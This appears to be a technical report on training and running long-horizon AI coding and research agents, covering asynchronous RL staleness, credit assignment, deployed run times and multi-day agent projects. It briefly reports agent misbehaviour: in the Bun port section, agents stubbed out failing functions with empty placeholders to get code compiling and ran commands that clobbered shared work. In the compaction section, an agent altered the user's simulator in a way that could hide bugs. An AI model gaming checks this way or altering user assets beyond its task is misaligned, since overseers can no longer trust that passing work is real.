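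Staleness grows with episode length. If the model is updated every half hour, a one-hour episode ends two updates behind the current model, a one-day episode 48 behind, and an eleven-day episode 528 behind. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model generates an episode from the lag that builds up while the finished episode waits to be used in training. Better scheduling can reduce the waiting lag, but the generation lag grows with episode length. Some systems reject episodes above a maximum lag, which will mostly remove the longest ones unless updates are rare.

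The evidence that stale data does harm comes largely from small models solving math problems:

- *GAC* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with lags of 0, 8, 16 and 32 updates, and training became less stable as the lag grew.
- In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, allowing a larger lag slowed the early learning of an 8-billion-parameter model.
- *Stale but Stable* (2026) compared two runs that differed only in lag. At a lag of 1, the benchmark score stayed near 0.30. At a lag of 8, it peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14.

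Older game-playing agents learned from stale data without much trouble. Beren speculates that language models have more trouble because pretraining tunes them so finely that an update in a slightly wrong direction nearly always makes them worse.

Stale data is safer to train on with a smaller learning rate, which makes each update change the weights less. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that the largest stable learning rate is roughly proportional to 1/S, where S is the staleness. If staleness increases eightfold, each update can be only about an eighth as large, so the total amount the model can safely change during one episode stays about the same however many updates fit into it. If this result carries over to agents, asynchronous training keeps GPUs busy during long episodes but doesn't remove much of the delay those episodes cause. The result may not carry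 over exactly, and many small updates also average out more noise than one large one.

In practice, systems keep the lag low. ROLLART, which limits staleness, cut the time per training step by a factor of 2.05 compared with a synchronous system. A production version ran for a week on more than 3,000 GPUs.

Ordinary asynchronous training was slower for QwenGyre's hours-long episodes than having all the GPUs switch between generating attempts and updating the model. The 48 updates took 134.6 hours asynchronously and 91.5 hours with switching, because the GPUs reserved for updates were idle while long attempts were still running. Wang and colleagues' system, which moves GPUs from one job to the other a few at a time, took 75.4 hours.

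All three setups save time by making several updates between rounds or by starting some attempts early. Wang and colleagues give the resulting average staleness as

E[d] = φ + (μ − 1) / 2

Here μ is the number of updates before attempts switch to the new weights, and φ is the number of extra batches started in advance. One of their settings, μ = 3 and φ = 0.5, gives a staleness of 1.5 updates. That is low for attempts lasting hours, but only because updates are also slow, about one every 1.6 hours for the largest model.

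Evolution strategies, a different kind of training algorithm, might tolerate much older data. They make small random changes to a model's weights, score each changed model, and move the weights toward the changes that did well. In *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026), an agent trained this way on a simulated shopping site, with data up to 128 updates old, finished 3.9 points below one trained synchronously. In another test, which mixed fresh data with data up to 128 updates old, it scored 66.4% against 72.7%. Gao and colleagues give the length of episodes on this site as 5 to 30 turns, so the experiment provides little evidence about long episodes.

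### Partial rollouts

A partial rollout pauses an unfinished attempt and continues it with the new weights after the update, as Moonshot does for Kimi K3. In Uni-Agent's timing comparison, partial rollouts cut the time for 200 training steps from 95.6 hours to 45.8, or from about 29 minutes per step to 14, while the success rate stayed within a narrow range.

The resulting episode has early turns by an older model and later turns by a newer one, so part of it is still stale. Pausing also requires a harness and an environment that can stop and resume at any point. Wang and colleagues train with Claude Code, a commercial coding agent whose internals they can't change, and they say such harnesses offer no general way to save a running attempt and restore it. They keep the attempt running instead and send its requests to other GPUs.

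Halving the time per step lets developers double the episode length at the same cost, but going from one-hour to one-day episodes would require a 24-fold increase.

### Raising the turn limit during training

Early in training, a weak agent gains little from a high turn limit because it spends the extra turns on a search that has already gone wrong. Tai and colleagues therefore raised the limit in stages. The limit for their 9-billion-parameter agent was 25 turns for the first 5 training steps, 50 for the next 10, and 75 for the last 10, with a 128K context throughout. Generating the attempts took 14.8 minutes per step in the first stage and an average of 25.3 minutes per step after that, with a peak of 36.2 minutes.

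For comparison, they also trained an agent with a limit of 75 turns from the start. Early on, it did about as well as an agent with a limit of 25, but then it got worse. The higher limit may not have caused the decline. Both agents were also learning from a stronger teacher model that rated their tokens, and the 25-turn agent's score fell too when the teacher was used for more than five steps. The comparison still supports the conclusion that 75 turns brought little benefit early in training.

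Even in the main run, the average number of tool calls rose only from 14.3 in the first five steps to 21.7 in the last five. The average attempt at the end of training would have fit within the original limit. Failed attempts used more calls than successful ones at every step, which means many of the extra calls went to searches that found nothing.

The main run used the teacher for its first five steps, which gave the agent a training signal on every token while its success rate was low. This works for a 9-billion-parameter model, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use as a teacher.

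### Credit for single actions

If a system could estimate the chance of success after every action, it could credit each action with the change. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, use this rule:

Aₜ = rₜ + V(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)

V(xₜ) is the expected final score before action t, and rₜ is any reward that the action earns immediately. Suppose an agent starts with an expected score of 0.25 and finds the bug, which raises the value to 0.60. It then deletes a file it needs, which lowers the value to 0.20, and restores the file and passes with a score of 1. The three actions get +0.35, −0.40 and +0.80. These add up to 0.75, the final score minus the starting expected score, but the deletion now gets negative credit.

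The difficulty is finding V. Ma and colleagues return to two saved points in an attempt, let the model continue four times from each, and train a small value predictor on the results. This takes 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment and 1.25 times as much time as their comparison method. Success rates rose by 2.2 to 4.2 percentage points in three simulated environments, with the largest gain in the one with the longest episodes. All three allow at most 50 turns and are easy to reset. Restoring a half-finished software project with running servers and continuing it eight times would take far more resources.

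Ren and colleagues use a critic without any extra attempts. Their method assigns credit mainly by turn, then adjusts it for the tokens within each turn. On a web search benchmark, their 4-billion-parameter agent reached 48.1%, compared with 39.3% for GRPO and 43.8% for the best of the other methods, with one training run per setting. In their best setting, the weight on later changes in the critic's estimate falls by 20% with each turn, so a change 20 turns later gets only about 1% of the full weight. Beyond that range, the method depends almost entirely on the critic detecting early that something has gone right or wrong.

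A critic can also judge each attempt by itself, which removes the need to wait for a whole group. According to Wolfe, GLM-5.2's developers switched from group comparisons to a critic for long tasks because their system splits very long attempts into varying numbers of pieces, which makes attempts at the same task hard to compare. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model.

### Intermediate rewards

Developers can also reward partial success directly instead of estimating the value of each step. A score based on the share of tests passed contains more information than a pass or fail, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Dwarkesh suggests rewarding good reasoning early in a failed attempt, but adds that DeepSeek found this hard to measure when developing R1, an early reasoning model.

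The drawback is that someone has to decide what counts as progress, and training then optimizes that definition. Wolfe describes an experiment in which a math model lost half a point for writing code that didn't run. The penalty did not improve results, possibly because the model became too cautious about writing code. Tai and colleagues take 0.1 points off for repeated searches and for giving up after fewer than three tool calls, and use a language model to give partial credit for incomplete answers. Because the language model's scores for the same answer vary slightly, they leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With only two attempts in a group, that division would produce the same advantages from a meaningless score difference of 0.02 as from a real difference of 0.5.

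### What a cut-off teaches

When an attempt reaches its limit, the simplest choice is to score it as a failure, but *SWE-Master* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. Its 32-billion-parameter coding agent had up to 150 turns and 90 minutes per attempt. Early in training, about 20% of attempts ran out of turns, time or tokens, often because the agent kept writing and rerunning tests without submitting its fix. These attempts all scored zero, but 24.3% of them had already solved the problem when the unfinished work was tested. Training therefore treated a correct fix as a failure in roughly one attempt in 20. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

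The alternative is to leave such attempts out of the update, as Together AI and Cao and colleagues do. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), on training a research agent, and *Video-o3* (2026), on training a model to search long videos, both use a version in which the cut-off attempt still counts toward the group's average but its own advantage is set to zero. Like MACO-RL, SWE-Master instead tests the unfinished work and gives partial credit, which SWE-Master sets at half the normal score.

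If two attempts in a group of eight pass, five submit a wrong fix, and one has the right fix but gets cut off, the GRPO formula gives the following advantages.

| Treatment of the cut-off attempt | Two passes | Cut-off attempt | Five wrong fixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score it as a failure | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Leave it out of the update | +1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Test the work and give half the score | +1.60 | +0.44 | −0.73 |

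Scoring the attempt as a failure makes the model less likely to repeat any of its steps, including those that found and fixed the bug. It also discourages long exploration, a concern raised in both *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and the work of Cao and colleagues.

Suppose the cut-off agent had instead been stuck in a loop. Leaving the attempt out still gives an advantage of zero, so the loop goes unpunished, as Golubev and colleagues objected. Testing the work gives a score of zero and an advantage of −0.58, the same as any other failure. Of the three treatments, only testing gives different advantages in the two cases, but it requires a task where partial work can be tested.

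Golubev and colleagues penalize length, but when an attempt in QwenGyre times out, Wang and colleagues score the work without any deduction for lateness. They discard it only if the overall time runs out before the system can produce a valid score. This happened to only 0.87% of attempts with the smaller model. With the largest model, it happened to the slowest attempt in 38% of tasks, even though they had extended the limit, so many of the longest attempts contributed nothing to training.

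SWE-Master also tells the agent after every turn how many of its 150 turns remain, so that it can plan its work to fit. An agent trained this way learns to pace itself to that limit.

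## How long deployed agents run

A coding agent typically works for less than a minute before it finishes or needs the user again. The longest projects with published accounts lasted 11 to 14 days, but many agents shared the work, and most of them probably ran for minutes or hours at a time. Anthropic has also described one session in which an agent worked for a day and a half.

### Ordinary use

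The main public data on run times come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic measured the time from when Claude started working until it finished, stopped with a question or the user interrupted it. Anthropic calls this period a turn, but this report calls it a "stretch" to avoid confusion with the single turns of the agent loop.

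The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that one stretch in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the doubling of users between January and mid-February may have changed the mix of sessions, and that people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for narrower work tasks. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, interprets the same chart as a dip followed by a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

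An extreme percentile like the 99.9th depends heavily on who uses the product. Suppose 0.1% of stretches last over 45 minutes, and then newcomers who never run the agent that long double the total number of stretches. The share over 45 minutes halves and the 99.9th percentile falls, even though the earlier users work as they did before. The percentile also depends on how fast the model generates text. Anthropic offers a mode of Opus 4.6 that generates text 2.5 times as fast, so a 45-minute stretch spent entirely on generating text would take 18 minutes in that mode.

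A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measures length in actions, such as reading a file or running a command. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four stretches averaging about 10 actions each, or roughly 40 actions in total, though some stretches went over 100. A message from a user with little knowledge of the task led to about five actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per message.

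Session length is a better measure than stretch length for judging whether agents reach unfamiliar states, because an agent keeps its earlier work in context when a new message ends a stretch. Stretch times therefore understate how long these histories get. If a user answers a question every 20 minutes for three hours, the data show nine short stretches, but the agent has a three-hour history. However, the user's answers may also keep the agent from getting stuck in a loop, as can happen in long unattended runs.

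Many stretches end because Claude asks the user a question. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they do so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of stretches compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, whereas beginners approve each action beforehand.

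Both studies leave out the uses where long runs are most likely. They cover only interactive sessions, but a script can start Claude Code with nobody present, and Anthropic says that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Many companies also build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot reliably link these agents' requests into sessions, so it has no run times for them. It can only classify individual tool calls, and it found signs of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The true shares are probably lower, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

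### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from its first study that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can work more autonomously than they do in practice. It gives three pieces of evidence.

The longest stretches grew smoothly. Anthropic argues that if model ability alone determined their length, the curve would jump whenever a new model came out. The smooth rise does suggest that something else was changing, such as users' trust, the tasks they chose or the product itself. But it doesn't show how much ability was going unused, because a steadily improving product would produce the same curve even if none was. The chart also shows a seven-day average over all users, which would blur a jump if people moved to a new model gradually.

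From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled. Over the same period, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, so employees were giving the agent more autonomy. However, better models could explain both changes, in which case autonomy kept up with ability and did not necessarily lag behind it.

The third is a comparison with METR's time horizon. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile stretch was about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers measure different things and says in a footnote that it does not try to reason across them. It still concludes that together they suggest users give models less latitude than the models can handle.

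The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes the person five hours in about 43 minutes, so some of the 42-minute stretches may already have been tasks of that size. A 50% chance of failure also gives users good reason to assign smaller tasks. Most stretches are probably short because most requests are small, regardless of what the model could do with a larger one.

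The long projects described below are better evidence for an overhang. In early 2026, when only one interactive stretch in 1,000 lasted much more than half an hour, an Anthropic researcher got two weeks of useful work out of Opus 4.6. This required a purpose-built harness and extensive testing, so some of the unused ability was available only to people willing to do that work.

### Later figures from outside Anthropic

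By spring 2026 the longest stretches at some companies were about twice as long. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, jellyfishresearch analyzed Claude Code data from customers of Jellyfish, a company that links coding-agent use to software teams' output. The median stretch was 1 minute, the 95th percentile 8 minutes, the 99th 27 minutes and the 99.9th 94 minutes. The method can't record anything shorter than a minute, so its median is consistent with Anthropic's median of 45 seconds.

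The increase from 45 to 94 minutes may partly reflect growth over time and partly a difference in users, since Anthropic's figure covers everyone from hobbyists to large firms. Jellyfish attributes some of the increase to newer models. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes soon after release, then settled near 90 by late April. Since that is within Opus 4.6's range, the spike looks more like early users trying their hardest problems than a lasting change.

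Agents may spend much of this run time waiting. In a small sample of the longest stretches, Jellyfish found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another that made a routine check every ten minutes and produced nothing.

Stretches in the top 0.1% by length produced about 20 times as many commits (saved changes to the code) as those in the bottom 90%, and Jellyfish also calls the long-running agents more productive. But the top stretches lasted at least 94 minutes, while at least half of all stretches lasted a minute or less, so the long ones weren't clearly more productive per minute.

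### Run time inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (June 2026) reports total agent run time for the company's own staff, adding together the hours of agents that work at the same time. Employees at the 99th percentile of use regularly generate more than 60 hours of work a day with Codex. That requires an average of at least 2.5 agents running around the clock, or 7.5 during an eight-hour working day.

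The same publication reports how long the tasks that individual customers give Codex would take a person. In May 2026, 70.2% of sampled users made at least one request that would take a person over an hour, and 25.6% made at least one that would take over eight hours. A language model estimated these times from transcripts, and OpenAI describes the estimates as directional. The percentages are shares of users, not requests, so someone who made one request of over eight hours and 500 small ones counts fully toward the 25.6%.

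By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of run time each) for every workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, total agent run time had been lower than total human working time.

As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, 3.1 agent-workdays come to 24.8 hours, and the total includes parallel sessions and subagents, the helper agents that another agent starts. Very different ways of working would produce the same number:

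- one agent running almost without a break, day and night;
- three agents running through the working day;
- 99 runs of 15 minutes;
- nearly 2,000 runs of 45 seconds.

OpenAI also reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once, so at least part of the increase in run time comes from parallel work. Use also varies widely around the average. In mid-August the median researcher used just over $600 of computation a day at public prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000.

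Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A researcher who completes a six-hour task with an agent may have restarted or redirected it several times, in which case the log would contain several shorter runs.

OpenAI published a second report on November 18. Udinmwen's (2026) article about it, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts top researchers' spending at up to $23,000 a day. This figure is weak evidence of how long any one run lasts, because spending also rises with the number of agents and the price of the model.

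### Three kinds of long project

When a company reports that AI worked on something for eleven days, it could mean three things:

- one agent worked continuously, with each action following from its own earlier ones;
- many agents worked in parallel or in succession, each on a part of the project;
- people steered the project daily, and agents worked between their corrections.

The length gap depends on how long a single agent runs continuously, because only a long continuous run takes the agent into states that short training episodes never reach. A project shared by many agents can last for weeks without any of them reaching those states. Daily steering makes runs even shorter if each correction starts a new one.

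The best-documented long projects mostly combine parallel agents with some degree of steering.

| Project | Duration | Agents | Output tokens | Human involvement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C compiler | 2 weeks | 16 | 140 million | Built and revised the tests, but didn't direct the agents | Compiler that can build Linux |
| Bun port | 11 days | Up to 64 at once | – | Monitored and corrected the process on most days | Rust version that passes Bun's tests |
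| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Dozens | About 6 billion | Occasional comments on priorities | Complete computer-checked proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1.5 days for the main effort | 1, with about 60 subagents | 31 million over two sessions | A few prompts | New lower bound |

All four accounts come from Anthropic or its employees, who had reason to publish their successes. The accounts show what was possible with a strong model, a large budget and a skilled person designing the setup, but not how often such projects work.

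### The C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents to write a C compiler from scratch. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code, and no agent was in charge of the others. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file, so that no other agent would take it, then did the work and merged its changes into the shared version. When an agent's session ended, a script started a new one with an empty context.

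The project used nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. Sixteen agents running the whole time would total 5,376 agent-hours, so sessions averaged at most about 2.7 hours, though some may have been much longer. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or about a million read and 70,000 written per session. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, writing 70,000 tokens takes about 12 minutes. The rest of the time probably went to running tests, compiling code and reading, unless the agents were idle for much of the two weeks. Carlini found that Claude has no sense of time and will spend hours running tests if nothing stops it, so he added a quick option that runs only 1% or 10% of them.

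Carlini did not supervise the agents while they worked, but he kept changing their environment. For example, when new features often broke old ones late in the project, he added an automatic check that every change had to pass.

Carlini's largest intervention came when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Until then they had been fixing separate failing tests, which were easy to divide up. The kernel was one large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini then wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler, so each agent could look for bugs in different files. In METR's terms, this split one long task into many shorter ones.

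The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build a working Linux 6.9 for three types of processor. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the code it produces runs more slowly than code from GCC with all optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such weaknesses but mostly failed, because new changes kept breaking what already worked. The project cost just under $20,000, less than the $23,000 that Udinmwen gives for a single day's use by top OpenAI researchers.

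### The Bun port

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), explains how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rules out many kinds of memory error. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

Sumner divided the work into about 50 workflows, which ran over 11 days in May 2026. In most of them, one agent wrote or fixed code, two others reviewed it for faults, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once.

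Each agent's jobs were small. The main translation covered 1,448 files, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that it took about two days. With four agents per file, there were about 5,800 jobs. Even if 64 agents worked for the full 48 hours, the average job took at most about 32 minutes.

Sumner spent much of the 11 days reading outputs and correcting the process. Before any translation began, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, then tested the workflow on three files. When he started the full run, agents began undoing each other's work within about two minutes by running commands that affected the whole shared folder. He stopped them and banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders and wrote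 long comments to justify workarounds. He told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behavior stopped within hours.

Many of these mistakes would have spread through the whole codebase if nobody had been watching. The port is therefore good evidence of what agents can do with an expert supervising and a test suite of a million assertions, but weak evidence of what they can do unattended.

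Two days after the first full run of the test suite on Bun's servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23, and by May 14 the port passed on all six platforms. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 17. Willison (2026) checked his own installation of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that the project had not yet officially released, which supports Sumner's account.

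### Fermat's Last Theorem

From August 7 to 17, 2026, a team of Claude agents rewrote a version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n above 2, and Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the agents' work.

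The agents worked through Prove2Me, a platform from a Columbia University group that breaks a proof into separate statements and records how they depend on each other. Agents added statements, checked whether other agents' statements were true as written, and proved them. People wrote no mathematics and no Lean code apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally commented on priorities, for example asking for a particular theorem to be finished soon.

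The eleven days exclude some earlier attempts in which, according to Anthropic, agents made early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Switching to Prove2Me solved this. Material from the failed attempts still makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding automatically generated boilerplate.

The agents wrote about six billion tokens over eleven days, or roughly 6,300 per second. At 100 tokens a second each, that would take 63 agents writing without a pause. They proved 30,300 statements, so they averaged about 200,000 tokens per statement, which would take one agent 33 minutes at the same speed. This average includes planning, reviewing and failed proofs, and a few statements must have taken far more.

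This division into small pieces left repetition in the finished proof. In its own review, Claude noted that each statement had been proved in isolation. Roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and more than 300 files redeclare the same basic lemma. The C compiler had a similar problem, and Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code. A single mathematician or programmer working straight through would remember most of what they had already written.

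However, some agents kept continuity over several days. On the tenth day, one took just over two hours to finish a step that the team had estimated would take weeks. It explained that a proof it had written on Friday already contained the hard part. The agent could have relied on records on the platform, so this does not show that it worked in a single unbroken context. But it suggests that individual agents in this project had longer working histories than those in the Bun port.

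The result is unusually well checked. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems that the proof uses, then built them as one project, and two outside checking programs accepted the proof. Such checks matter in a project this long because agents made mistakes until the end. On the last day, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma.

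### One session for a day and a half

The closest case to one agent working continuously is an attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Sumner, who is not a mathematician, gave the problem to an unreleased research version of Claude in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, the model first tried 650 ideas without success. When Sumner told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. The work produced a new lower bound and used 31 million output tokens over two sessions.

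The coordinating agent had a single goal for a day and a half and chose the mathematical approach itself, so this run is longer than any single-agent run documented in the accounts of the compiler and the Bun port. But it delegated much of the work. Divided evenly among 61 agents, 31 million tokens is about 500,000 each, which an agent could write in under an hour and a half at 100 tokens a second. The coordinator may have spent most of the 36 hours waiting for its subagents, and its own history could contain fewer decisions than a few busy hours of programming.

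## How long runs are built from short segments

A run that lasts for days does not fit in one context window, so the harness divides it into segments that do, and passes summaries, notes and files from one segment to the next. A segment can therefore be as short as a training episode even when the whole run is hundreds of times longer. Ordinary training episodes lack the joins between segments, where the agent continues from a summary of work it can no longer see. Some developers now train on episodes that include joins, usually only a few per episode.

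### How a run continues past its context window

The usual method is compaction, in which the model summarizes its own history and continues from the summary, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, give exact settings for a coding agent with an 80,000-token context:

1. The agent works until fewer than 10,240 tokens of the context remain.
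2. The harness adds a request for a summary of the goal, the completed work, unresolved errors and plausible next steps.
3. The model writes the summary.
4. The harness starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns in full, and the agent carries on.

The files on disk stay as they were, but anything else the agent learned is kept only if it is in the summary or the last two turns. This applies even to the user's request, according to Li and colleagues' formula. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) uses a similar procedure but keeps the original request word for word.

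*Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush, March 2026) includes one of these summaries. It comes from a 170-turn task in which Cursor's coding model Composer had to compile the video game Doom to run on a simulated processor. Along the way, Composer reduced more than 100,000 tokens of history to about 1,000. The summary listed the files it had written, the errors it had fixed and the main open problem, which was that the game stopped before drawing its first frame. It also recorded that the agent had altered the user's simulator and that one of the changes could hide bugs, which the agent would otherwise have had little reason to suspect in the next segment.

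The alternative to compaction is a reset, in which a new agent starts with an empty context and reads the files the previous agent left, as in Carlini's compiler project. In March 2026, Anthropic explained when it uses each method in its harness for building whole applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it estimated that its context was nearly full. Compaction didn't fix this, but a reset did, provided the hand-off file contained enough for the next agent to continue. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each agent as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the same case to show how assumptions built into a harness go out of date.

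In the March harness, a planner, a code generator and an evaluator communicate through files. For one app, the planner turned a one-sentence request into 16 features spread over ten sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on the criteria for finishing it, and one agreement listed 27. The evaluator then clicked through the running app and reported faults. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also removed the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without them. The same kind of project can thus have many short segments with one model and a few long ones with the next, although these runs lasted hours rather than days.

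### Seventy loops on one game

Yan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, used a similar division of labor for a run of several days. Their agents built a first-person shooter from a requirements document and an otherwise empty folder, using Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol. People stepped in only to restore network or model access. By the time of the analysis, the agents had completed 70 loops, each with three sessions of the same model:

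- a planner reads the requirements, the code and the latest test results, and chooses a small piece of work;
- a developer carries it out, and is the only one allowed to change the code;
- a tester examines a frozen copy and records what works and what doesn't.

Yan and colleagues describe the project after loop t by its code Aₜ and its test evidence Eₜ. Each loop is then the step

(Aₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁) → (Aₜ, Eₜ)

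The requirements stay fixed, and the agents' conversations do not carry over.

Seventy loops make 210 sessions, not counting retries, so each day of run time adds just under 7 minutes to the average session. The average would reach an hour, the time limit in MACO-RL's training, only if the project lasted almost nine days. Token counts from a benchmark of smaller games also suggest short sessions. Three loops used 8.41 million cumulative tokens per game, or about 930,000 per session. At the 1,200 tokens per turn assumed in the earlier worked example, a session with an unbroken history would reach that total after about 39 turns. The true number depends on turn size, and developers' sessions are probably longer than the other two kinds, but the average is likely well within the 100 to 150 turns that recent training runs allow.

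The project was less like a training episode because its state carried over from one loop to the next. By loop 70, it had 81 recorded issues, of which 65 were closed and 16 were still open. In 17 cases, agents had to reopen an issue because a later change broke something that had already passed its tests. An agent in loop 60 may work for only half an hour, but it has to avoid breaking what the 59 earlier loops built.

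### What is new at a join

Suppose a developer trains an agent on 100-turn episodes and a user gives it a task that takes 2,000 turns. The run would be 20 times as long as a training episode if it were kept as one continuous history. If it is split into 20 segments of 100 turns, each segment is as long as a training episode, but there are 19 points where one segment ends and the next begins.

An ordinary coding episode starts from a person's request and a repository that people wrote. After a join between segments, the agent starts from its own summary and code it has partly rewritten, and either may contain its mistakes. The agent also has to write that summary, which it never has to do in an episode with a single context window.

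The stalled CORAL run described earlier is an example of an inherited mistake. Zhang and colleagues explain that CORAL restarts an agent by resuming its old conversation. The agents had already declared their solutions optimal in those conversations, so they mostly reached the same conclusion after restarting. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes a filter for such cases, which checks each entry in a new summary and removes reasoning unsupported by either the environment's output or previously saved notes.

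Li and colleagues measured how well ordinary training carries over to runs with joins. They trained two open models, with 30 and 106 billion parameters, and tested each with and without compaction. The table gives success rates in percent on 200 software issues from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model and training | Software issues, one window | Software issues, compaction | Terminal tasks, one window | Terminal tasks, compaction |
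| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30B, before this training | 47.3 | 50.5 | 14.6 | 13.5 |
| 30B, trained without joins | 52.5 | 48.2 | 16.9 | 12.4 |
| 30B, trained with joins | – | 56.0 | – | 20.2 |
| 106B, before this training | 57.8 | 59.8 | 18.0 | 21.3 |
| 106B, trained without joins | 58.3 | 62.5 | 20.2 | 23.6 |
| 106B, trained with joins | – | 66.4 | – | 26.2 |

Training without joins improved the smaller model within one window but made it slightly worse with compaction. The larger model improved in both settings. Skill learned in single-window episodes therefore sometimes carries over to compacted runs. Training with joins gave the best compacted results for both models.

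A mismatch can also arise when a model trained in one long window is run with compaction. Li and colleagues trained another version of the larger model in a single 160,000-token window. On software issues, this version scored 64.0% in one long window and 62.8% with compaction. The version trained with joins scored 66.4% with compaction and 61.8% in one long window. The differences are small, but each version did better in the format it had trained in.

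### Training that includes joins

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter agent to reproduce machine-learning papers, a task that can take more than 12 hours. They first trained it to imitate thousands of recorded runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. These runs were too long for the model's context window, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces. Each piece starts with the task and the part of the run where Claude read the paper, then skips to a later stretch of work. The model therefore practiced late parts of long runs without seeing everything that came before, and it had no summary of the missing part.

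Reinforcement learning followed in three stages, with time limits of two, four and six hours. When time ran out, another model graded the code produced so far, and every piece of the attempt received that grade as its reward.

| Training completed | Score on PaperBench |
| --- | --- |
| General agent training only | 38.6 |
| Imitation of split runs | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
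| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

The imitation stage accounts for 17.3 of the 24 points gained, and it lengthened the average attempt from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. A six-hour limit is very long compared with most published training runs, but still shorter than this agent's average attempt before reinforcement learning began. The step from four to six hours brought the largest gain of the three stages, but each stage built on the previous one, so some of that gain may come from more training rather than longer episodes. Reinforcement learning helped only a little on other kinds of work. Solved issues on SWE-bench Verified rose from 304 to 314 out of 500, and solved tasks on a hard terminal benchmark rose from 7 to 8 out of 48.

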